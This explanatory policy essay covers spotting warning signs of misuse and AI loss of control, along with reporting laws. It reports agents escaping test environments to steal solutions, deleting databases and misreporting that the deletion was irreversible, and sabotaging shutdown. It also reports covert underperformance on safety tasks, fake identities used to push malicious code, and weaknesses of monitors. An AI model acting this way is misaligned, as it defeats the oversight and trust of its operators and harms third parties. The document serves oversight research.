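Such a programme makes it possible to handle doubtful cases without accusing anyone. An anonymous user who asks about a dangerous virus would have to prove their identity before getting an answer.

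A trusted-access programme is much less useful for judging a government laboratory. The scientists in Anthropic's cases held genuine positions, and at least some had state funding, so their credentials would not have distinguished them from harmless colleagues. Anthropic would instead have to decide which institutions and countries to trust. That might well keep a weapons programme away from the best models, but it would also exclude the ordinary science that made up most of the 35 research efforts in the sweep.

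It also requires somebody to judge each institution. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 countries have formal systems for overseeing dual-use research. A careful laboratory elsewhere may therefore have no official approval to show.

Two outside experts read Anthropic's report before publication and supported its concerns. Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He too wants access limited to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the cases supported fears that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Both went further than the company, which says it cannot tell whether any of the scientists were developing weapons.

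Sceptics reply that outsiders cannot check any of this. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who accused Anthropic of publishing claims that "cannot be verified" and the media of repeating them. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions, countries and organisms because identifying people who may be innocent could harm them. That is a good reason, but it means readers have to take the company's word for its claims.

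The anonymous biologist makes a more specific version of this objection about the tests Anthropic uses to justify its safeguards. Outsiders can't see the questions in the company's biosecurity evaluations, so the biologist examined one of Anthropic's public biology benchmarks and reports several errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mouse genes. These errors are a reason to let independent specialists inspect the private evaluations, though they don't prove that the private ones are bad. Independent reviewers could also read the conversations from the September cases in confidence.

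### What mistakes cost people

A false alarm can put an innocent person in jail. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody, which cannot be undone if he is innocent. The Florida man, who was guilty, lost his job after his arrest, but an innocent person might lose theirs just as quickly, before any court had considered the evidence.

Police visits carry their own risks. OpenAI defended its original decision partly by saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people if officers arrived unannounced. Owen and Hayes call that concern "not entirely unreasonable" but argue that a company should not settle the question alone. Van Dort adds that a visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. The danger is probably greatest for someone in a mental health crisis, who is also more likely than most users to write something alarming.

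Losing an account does less harm, but a scientist or programmer can lose months of work and a tool they use every day. Refusals do less harm still, and most people rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The harm to research is harder to see because nobody records the experiments that scientists give up after repeated refusals.

Monitoring also affects people it never flags. Diab argues that many people use chatbots to work through difficult emotions in private, and that they will say less, or stop, if they think anything they type could reach the police. Neither he nor OpenAI offers data on how many would. If he is right, some lonely or frightened people will lose a place to talk, and companies will lose warning signs like the detailed plan the Florida man described, presumably because he thought nobody was reading.

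Trusted access requires users to give up some privacy about their work. Anthropic says it needs to retain data to detect misuse by approved users, so a company developing a new drug would have to let Anthropic keep a record of its unpublished research. Some firms may find that a bigger obstacle than showing identification.

### Should companies have to report threats?

Van Dort argues that AI companies should have to report threats of violence, and proposes a rule modeled on an American law on child sexual abuse material. Under that law, providers that know of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for not reporting it. For threats of violence, a body of experts would review companies' reports and decide which to pass on to the police. The European Union already requires online platforms to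 inform the authorities promptly about serious threats to life or safety.

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that these decisions are too important to leave to a company's private rules. OpenAI chose its own reporting threshold and later loosened it, and the Canadian government learned about both only after the shooting. A law could apply one threshold to every company and give staff clear permission to report a worrying case before it becomes an emergency.

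Threats are harder to review than child abuse images because the reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do. Possessing a child abuse image is already a crime, so the reviewer only has to recognise what it shows. Diab notes that trained clinicians find such predictions hard even when they know a patient's history and access to weapons.

A duty would also change who bears the burden of mistakes. If a company is fined for each case it misses but faces no penalty for false alarms, its own C in the rule for acting is close to zero, and it would do best to report almost everything, even though the burden on users and police has not changed. Lawsuits already push companies somewhat in this direction. Besides British Columbia, the family of a girl seriously injured in the shooting is suing OpenAI for negligence, according to Turki, and no company has faced comparable pressure over a referral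 that turned out to be wrong.

The American law on child abuse material does not require providers to search for it. A threat law with the same limit would protect privacy but would also let a company avoid the duty by reading fewer conversations. Requiring companies to search would prevent this, but it would make them monitor private conversations for the state, which Owen and Hayes say "sits uneasily" with Canada's constitutional rights.

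An expert body could screen out many of the false alarms before they reach the police. Banks in Canada already report suspicious transactions to such a body, which decides what to pass on. Diab objects that the staff of a body reviewing AI conversations would still be reading fragments without knowing anything about the person. They could get that context from police or health records, as the calculation above suggests, but then a flagged conversation would be enough for strangers to open someone's medical file.

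Van Dort concedes that a reporting law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly credible and imminent. A duty to report only clear threats would therefore mostly cover cases that OpenAI says it already refers, while extending it to doubtful threats would produce most of the false alarms that Diab fears.

Owen and Hayes would start with a regulator that can demand to see how companies flag conversations, what thresholds they use and how they handle referrals across borders. This seems the better first step because the regulator could compare referrals with what happened afterwards. Parliament would then know roughly how many innocent people a given threshold affects before making it compulsory.

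### Matching the response to the sign

Public debate about Tumbler Ridge has mostly focused on whether OpenAI should have called the police. Companies also have several milder options. Under the rule for acting, each has its own threshold because each does a different amount of harm to an innocent user. In the table, one unit of harm is the annoyance of a refused answer, and an attack does 100,000 units. All the figures are invented.

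| Response | Harm to an innocent user (C) | Harm avoided if the user is dangerous (L) | Worthwhile above this probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one answer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Require proof of identity | 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Ban the account | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Refer to the police | 5,000 | 50,000 | 9% |

When several responses pass their thresholds, the best single response is the one with the largest expected benefit, pL − (1 − p)C. If the probability of danger is 1%, the identity check has the largest benefit, about 20 units compared with 9 for a refusal. A ban would do slightly more harm than good, and a referral would do much more harm than good. At 20%, a referral is by far the best choice.

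Closer review is missing from the table because it prevents nothing by itself. It is meant to change p before anyone takes a step that is hard to undo. A reviewer who reads the rest of the conversation may find six months of draft chapters, or a list of the places a former girlfriend visits. Review is therefore the natural response to a weak sign, but it takes away some privacy and requires staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. If reviewers reach a conversation a week late, the company needs another response in the meantime.

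While a sign is still ambiguous, a model can immediately give a more cautious answer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would share less information that someone could misuse when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, and it plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on hurting someone (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). It is also limiting details of past mass attacks for all users, which slightly inconveniences historians but avoids having to guess which users are dangerous.

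Requiring proof of identity is a better response to signs of biological misuse than to signs of planned violence. Innocent users can regain access by showing who they are, so the requirement burdens them much less than a ban would, while still deterring many people who want to stay hidden. If someone is thinking about shooting people, having their name and address would help the police later but would do little to prevent the attack.

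For violence, a ban is often the worst option, though it looks like a sensible middle course. A person with a gun can use it without a chatbot, so closing the account removes little of the danger. It also ends the conversation in which the company might have seen the plan become more definite, unless the person opens another account and the company recognises them. A ban does more for biological research and cyberattacks, where the model's help is itself part of the danger, but it may not keep the person out for long. The operator behind the first of Anthropic's biological cases was back within days.

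Sometimes the right decision is to take no action. A single question about poison from someone who has never mentioned a victim falls well below every threshold in the table, and refusing to answer protects nobody if the information is in any library. A referral is appropriate when a user has named a person and described a plan, or when a reviewer has found enough elsewhere in the account to make an attack a realistic possibility. The Florida case clearly met that standard. In June 2025, by contrast, the reviewers had alarming conversations but no definite plan. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed them to close the account or call the police, but nobody was required to review the case again in July.

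## What precedes harmful acts by AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm without anyone intending it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found an autonomous agent inside its systems. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and gone to Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a think tank's analysis of that summer's incidents, reports that the agent took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

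Investigators who suspect a person can look for a motive, purchases and accomplices. An AI agent may have none of these, because it already has a computer, can do most steps itself, and may be pursuing exactly the task its operator set. But an agent can also leave much the same sign as a human attacker, for example by looking for money nobody offered it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to register an account on a software site.

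Agents also act quickly. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to *a safer future with ai agents*, a blog post by the security vendor Zenity. The Hugging Face intrusion took days, but the models acted every 22 seconds on average. A monitor may therefore have days to notice a long operation but only seconds to stop a single destructive command.

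An agent leaves far better records than a person does. Its operator can usually log every command, and often the reasoning the model writes before acting. The operator can also stop an agent by mistake without falsely accusing anyone. If a pause costs $5 of an employee's time and could prevent a $50,000 loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above about one in 10,000. False alarms still add up, because a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions would interrupt a harmless 1,000-step task about ten times.

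### Seven indicators of loss of control

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology proposed seven indicators of loss of control. They adapted a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and military build-ups.

| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its operators do not share while appearing to cooperate |
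| Manipulation | Finds and exploits vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs, by false statements or by leaving things out |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, tools or help beyond what its operators allowed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that only looked like the intended one in training |
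| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour while in use |

Researchers demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in a game. They trained a program on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, so going right always led to the coin. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and kept going right.

The indicators overlap. In 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but all three labels rest largely on the agent hiding its mistake.

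Counting one behaviour as three indicators can badly exaggerate a risk. Suppose each indicator multiplies the odds of a serious loss of control by 5, and the odds start at one in 10,000. Three independent indicators would multiply the odds by 125, to about one in 80. If the three all reflect the same behaviour, the odds rise only to one in 2,000.

Most of the evidence also comes from tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues group their observations under 11 headings, eight of which rest on experiments, training or evaluations. Of the other three, one concerns changes in a public chatbot's behaviour, one concerns security flaws in published AI-written code, and only the deleted database is an incident involving an agent at work.

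Researchers often design such tests to bring out the behaviour they are looking for. Palisade Research, for example, told models that it was about to shut down the computer they were working on. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made such sabotage less common, but some models still did it. The test shows that a model can resist shutdown, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Tests can also understate the danger, since models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested or monitored.

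The framework has had one success. In February, none of its 11 headings was called "unauthorised resource acquisition", although one included models copying themselves to outside servers. By August, the Institute had found that indicator in all the summer's incidents it analysed. The framework included the indicator in advance, so hindsight cannot explain the match, though the category is broad enough that some incident was likely to fit it.

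### Which warning level applies

The table gives the main criteria for the framework's warning levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
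| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally fail, and harm occurs at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the level in February. In August the Institute placed the summer's incidents at level 2 because agents had affected real systems and the incidents shared an indicator.

Level 2 is a reasonable judgement, but the written criteria could support a higher level. The UK AI Security Institute reported an agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The Institute for Security and Technology found three indicators in that case, which meets one of the criteria for level 4. The Replit incident, a year earlier, met three of the four level 4 criteria because it had three indicators, involved concealment and caused measurable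 harm.

The framework doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all the criteria for a level or only one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma, one of the authors, distinguishes level 3 from level 4 more simply, by whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the Replit case stays below level 4 because the data was recoverable, despite the agent's claim that it wasn't. If a government attached emergency powers to level 4, officials could disagree about whether they already had them.

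### Traces an outsider might find

An agent's operator can read its logs, but outsiders have to rely on the traces it leaves in public. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked which of these traces might reveal a loss of control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields including AI security, arms control intelligence and human rights investigations.

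They considered two kinds of threat. In the first, an agent escapes from where it was running and acquires resources for itself. In the second, an institution deliberately deploys an agent, which then goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example of the second is an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

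Bollinger and colleagues give priority to the second threat because today's agents already have the abilities it requires. It is also harder to detect from outside, because the agent may have permission to be where it is, as the Amazon agent did, while an escaped agent has to connect to somewhere it should not be.

They rated 12 traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal:

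| Feasibility | Value | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Conversations that users publish; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs |
| Medium | High | Network traffic to companies that run AI models; explanations that hide what an agent is doing |
| Low without regulatory access | High | Unexpected outside connections or copies of the agent |
| High | Medium | Procurement and budget records; public code repositories; incident databases |
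| Medium | Medium | Suppliers' security records; recurring habits in how agents set up infrastructure; odd decision-making |
| Medium | Low | Continuous activity at an inhuman pace |

The interviewees had most confidence in network traffic as a warning sign. Advanced models need so much computing power that a few cloud companies run most of them, so an agent using one usually has to keep contacting those companies. Harmless agents do the same, so the traffic alone is almost no evidence of danger. It becomes useful when it comes from an unexpected place, such as a hospital computer that has no reason to run an agent. Monitoring this traffic could still miss an agent that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, because it would not need to contact a provider.

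Excessively thorough work has a similar weakness as a warning sign. Interviewees repeatedly endorsed it, but many customers ask for thorough work, and coding agents often do more than their users want.

The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements of sensitivity or precision. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks "have not been validated against real-world incidents, because none have been confirmed". They use "incidents" to mean confirmed losses of control, since they cite hundreds of cases of lesser misbehaviour. They propose an independent international monitoring body but accept that no one could use public information alone to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

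The Hugging Face intrusion began to come to light about three weeks after the paper appeared. Unexpected outside connections are the trace that best fits the intrusion, and the paper rates them as valuable but hard for outsiders to monitor. Hugging Face's own defences detected the agent after it was already inside.

### Counting incidents from posts on X

Published conversations are the one trace that someone already collects on a large scale. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, searches the social network X for them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how it works:

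1. Software collects posts that mention AI, use words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant.
3. A stronger model scores the evidence of scheming in each remaining post from 0 to 9.
4. The researchers keep posts that score at least 5, merge duplicates and remove experiments.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the first step collected about 3.4 million posts. The second reduced these to 183,420. Of those, 895 scored at least 5, and they described 698 separate incidents. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer maintainer of a popular charting library after he rejected its code.

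The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. The model's scores matched the human consensus slightly more closely than the two human reviewers' scores matched each other (0.77 versus 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model therefore scores posts much as experts do, but both can be fooled by a fake screenshot.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3, so more posting probably does not explain the whole increase in incidents. However, neither comparison corrects for the number of agents in use, and a fivefold growth in use would account for the whole increase.

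Later figures make the trend less clear. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) both emphasise the increase, but July's total is about ten incidents a day, the same as in the month to 12 March. If the Observatory counted the same way throughout, incidents had fallen by almost half by June and then returned to their earlier level.

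Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard these behaviours as precursors to more serious scheming. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until there are more serious cases to study. The method also depends on a user noticing something odd and posting it, so it is least likely to catch an agent that hides its actions well.

### Predicting the act from the steps before it

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a monitor can predict an unethical act rather than recognize it afterward. It contains 1,000 paired action sequences from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Both sequences in a pair involve the same task, but one is ethical throughout, while the other serves a hidden objective and eventually includes an openly unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before that act and has to predict whether one will follow.

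In one example, someone running university admissions publishes the criteria, changes their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is normal, but together they may prepare for admitting candidates chosen in advance.

The score is F1, which combines precision (P) and sensitivity (S):

F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

Half of the cases are unethical, so a monitor that flags every case has a precision of 0.5, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Any useful monitor has to exceed that F1. The table gives averages across the five subjects.

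| Monitor | First 40% of the earlier steps | All the earlier steps | Unethical act included |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 0.907 | 0.831 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.995 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.258 | 0.839 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.184 | 0.727 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, a specialised safety model | 0.043 | 0.222 | 0.860 |

The models recognise unethical acts much more easily than they predict them. Gemma3-27B was almost perfect when it could see the act and fairly good when the steps stopped just before it, but with only the first 40% of the earlier steps it did far worse than a monitor that flags everything. The safety model could hardly ever predict an unethical act, though it could recognise one. GPT-5-mini appears to be an exception, but its score may be inflated because it also wrote the sequences.

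People did best at prediction, although the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with one another only moderately. They also scored lower when they could see the act, which is odd and suggests that the columns may not be strictly comparable.

The researchers tested the monitors on equal numbers of ethical and unethical cases, which understates the share of alarms that would be false in real use. They therefore recalculated precision for a population in which 8% of cases are unethical, an estimate borrowed from malicious requests to chatbots. Gemma3-27B misses 14% of unethical sequences, and its precision falls to 35% in this population, which implies that it also flags about 14% of ethical sequences.

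Agents probably misbehave much less often than that. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in July 2026, it found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Gemma3-27B's error rates would give these results:

| Share of cases that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the benchmark | 86% |
| 8% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 6 in 141,006 | 0.03% |

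In the last row, the monitor would catch about five of the six runs and wrongly flag nearly 20,000 others.

Testing on equal numbers of ethical and unethical cases can also make the wrong monitor look better. Qwen3-8B scores 0.727 without reasoning and 0.627 when it reasons before answering, and the paper concludes that reasoning makes models worse at the task. But reasoning cuts its false-positive rate from about 7% to 1%. When 8% of cases are unethical, reasoning gives the higher F1, about 0.67 compared with 0.54. The version that reasons misses more unethical cases, but an operator with few investigators might still prefer it.

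OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the benchmark and missed 31% of the unethical sequences. If it was tested on 500 harmless sequences, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean more than 800 false alarms in Anthropic's 141,006 runs. No model in the main comparison met the researchers' standard for a useful monitor, which was to miss at most 25% of unethical cases and have a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases are harmful.

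The reasoning models missed cases mostly because they trusted official-looking procedures or judged each step separately. The espionage group of 2025 benefited from the second weakness when it divided its attack into tasks that looked harmless.

The sequences in *PreAct-Bench* have at most ten steps, compared with 17,600 at Hugging Face, so it is unclear how well the scores apply to long operations. The benchmark also assumes that the agent has a hidden objective, but in the incidents of summer 2026, agents mostly seem to have been trying too hard to finish their assigned task, and some wrote down what they were doing.

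### What came before the incidents of 2026

Several signs of the Hugging Face intrusion were available weeks ahead. Earlier OpenAI models had run into the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, which counts as a near miss. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had worked together in early May to plan the intrusion, about two months before Hugging Face announced it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other cases that came to light afterwards, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions and agents that attacked a software repository.

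Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, so these signs gave no warning. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including this one. Any of the 80 that happened before July could have been a warning if OpenAI had noticed and investigated it. Still, nobody knows how often agents discuss plans like these without acting on them, so the precision of such a sign is unknown.

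In July, Anthropic found six test runs in which Claude had access to real systems. One included perhaps the clearest precursor of the year. Before publishing a piece of software, Claude wrote that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and was "not okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, as it had been told, and published the software, which ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. A monitor reading that reasoning could have paused the run. Anthropic instead found the runs by searching its records after the Hugging Face disclosure, about three months after the earliest run.

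In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the agent created false identities, a detectable sign, before its malicious code could be accepted. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code. Reviewing code before accepting it is an ordinary safeguard that works without predicting who is dangerous.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that all these incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These conditions are also precursors, and a company can check for them before a test begins, without interpreting the agent's behavior. Most tests run under these conditions may end harmlessly, but closing an unneeded internet connection takes so little effort that even a small risk justifies it.

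Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so the attempt to get past the restriction could often have served as a warning. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It is unclear from Anthropic's public account whether anything suspicious came first. If the model just filled in the form, the only precursor was its access to a live website, and a monitor would have had seconds to act. The submission was in Anthropic's own records, so it should have been easy to detect afterwards, but the company took about two months to find and report it. The police had marked the tip as spam. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

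From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI acted on a precursor if the harm in question is an attack on another company, like the one in July, but if the harm is the model getting out of its test environment, it had already happened. Nobody can know whether an attack would have followed without the pause.

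OpenAI reported in November that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have been fast enough to prevent nearly all of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the agent that deleted a database in nine seconds would have finished before the order took effect. For commands like that, the operator has to require approval in advance or withhold the permission.

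Containment only helps with dangers an operator can recognise. Researchers interviewed in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

**Covert underperformance.** OpenAI reported on 4 November that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on these tasks, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

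The gap grew during training, which was a precursor, but only someone comparing large numbers of matched tasks could have seen it. The model failed about 90 of 100 safety items, and about 84 of those failures would have been expected anyway. A reviewer reading one failure at a time would struggle to tell which were the other six. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. These signs are more specific, although models also do such things through ordinary incompetence.

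## Who can see the signs and who must report them

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see an intruder but not where it came from. OpenAI had its agents' records but took several days to realise that its agents were responsible, according to *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article in the Oman Observer by Jen Easterly, who led the American government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025.

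Often one organisation sees a precursor while another has the context to understand it or the power to respond. The case for acting early, however, assumes that whoever sees a precursor can act on it in time.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Conversations, accounts and agents' commands on its own servers | Refuse, ban or refer to the police |
| Cloud firm | Rented computing, network traffic and bills | Suspend the customer |
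| Payment firm | Who paid whom, when and how much | Block the payment or report it |
| DNA supplier | The ordered sequence and the customer's identity | Ask questions or cancel the order |
| Police | Tips, criminal records and whatever a court lets them search | Search and arrest |
| The public | A friend's behaviour, or a chatbot's odd reply | Tell someone |

Bollinger and colleagues point out that the cloud firms and model providers with the most revealing network records are not the organisations that monitor for AI safety risks. They expect few of these firms to share data voluntarily, given their commercial incentives. They also identify a gap between developers, who test a model before release, and regulators, who look at harm afterwards. Between release and harm, an agent may work for months inside a hospital or ministry whose staff never examine its logs.

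People with access to a record may not study it. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports that officers in one war approved an AI system's choice of target in as little as 20 seconds. A person was formally in charge each time, but had almost no chance of noticing a mistake.

### Five harmless pieces

Suppose a man is trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and five organisations each know one thing about him. The last column gives an invented likelihood ratio, the number by which each sign multiplies the odds that he is dangerous.

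| Who | What they know | Innocent explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | He asked about a virus and got a refusal | He is a student | 20 |
| Cloud firm | He rents computing for biology software | He does research | 3 |
| Payment firm | He bought used laboratory equipment | He is starting a company | 10 |
| DNA supplier | He withdrew an order rather than send paperwork | He found a cheaper supplier | 50 |
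| Police | A former colleague reported his threats | They had quarrelled | 10 |

If the odds that he is dangerous start at one in 10 million, the DNA supplier's evidence alone raises them to one in 200,000, which is too low to justify an investigation. Multiplying all five likelihood ratios gives 300,000, which raises the chance to about 3%, enough to justify a careful inquiry.

This multiplication overstates the risk because three of the signs tend to occur together in harmless people. Anyone who starts a small biotechnology company may ask about viruses, rent computing and buy used equipment. If those three signs together multiply the odds by only 20, the chance after all five pieces of evidence is about one in 1,000.

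To join the pieces, someone would have to establish that an email address, a cloud account, a card number, a delivery address and a name in a police file belong to the same man. They would also need legal permission. American AI and cloud companies can generally volunteer customers' data to the government only in an emergency, and this case looks like an emergency only after someone has joined the pieces.

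The organisations would also have to trust whoever kept the joined file. If 1% of a country's 100 million adults produce at least one of the five signs, the file would cover a million people, nearly all of them innocent. A DNA supplier has good reason not to send its customers' unpublished research to such a file.

A narrower approach is to start with the strongest sign. The DNA supplier reports the withdrawn order, and the police then ask a court for access to the other records. This is close to what Jonas and Harper recommended for counterterrorism, and it exposes far fewer people's records. It would miss someone who leaves only weak signs, but that seems acceptable if it avoids keeping a file on a million people.

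### Open-weight models as a blind spot

If the man runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the first row of the table doesn't apply, because no AI company receives his questions. If he doesn't rent computing power either, the second row also doesn't apply.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best models, depending on the ability. It reports that these models are involved in many misuse incidents, and that people can tamper with them and use them without oversight.

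Monitoring then has to rely on hosting, purchases or outcomes. A cloud firm can see that a customer has rented powerful machines, but thousands of lawful businesses rent the same ones. Purchases help when the harm requires materials, as making a pathogen does. Fraud may require no purchases, so the first sign may be a victim's complaint.

Critics of strict monitoring argue that it drives dangerous users to open-weight models, where nobody can monitor them. Suppose 100 dangerous people use a company's model. Under loose monitoring, five leave and the company catches 38 of the remaining 95, or 40%. Under strict monitoring, 30 leave and it catches 35 of the remaining 70, or 50%. Strict monitoring catches fewer people in this example, although the 30 who leave have to use a weaker model.

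It is unknown how many people switch to open-weight models after a ban, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Attackers still steal access keys to hosted models, underground prices for premium accounts more than doubled in a year, and one of the scientists Anthropic banned was back within days. This suggests that many people would rather evade a ban than switch. But Google found a China-linked group that appeared to run open-weight models on computers it had broken into. Company investigators mostly see the people who stay or come back, so their reports probably understate how many leave.

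Harmless users also leave hosted services for open-weight models. A drug company may do so because it doesn't want anyone else to store its research. Using an open-weight model is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent.

The developer of an open-weight model has its last chance to act before release. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider currently the hardest safeguard to remove. They add that prevention alone is unreliable once a model is public, so societies must also be able to withstand misuse. If open-weight models stay 3 to 12 months behind hosted ones, monitoring hosted models for dangerous new abilities gives about that much time to prepare.

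### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the parameters that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
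2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. So only the deception category covers a precursor, and it does so only under strict conditions.

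In a case described earlier, an agent invented online identities to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. That does not fit the category, because the agent was deceiving someone other than its developer. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no reported injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage. It would therefore qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI, and getting past a technical barrier is not necessarily deception.

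The law also barely covers dangerous users. A developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a user describing a planned shooting does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

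As first signed, the New York law required companies to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. That wording would have covered more precursors, including many near misses. The final version replaced it with California's definition, which spares companies from working with two definitions but loses most of the early warning.

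Illinois also requires reports to its emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The Senate's version of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists the same four categories.

The European Union has two sets of rules. The first covers the most capable general-purpose models, and its enforcement began in August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), to show that they comply. The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

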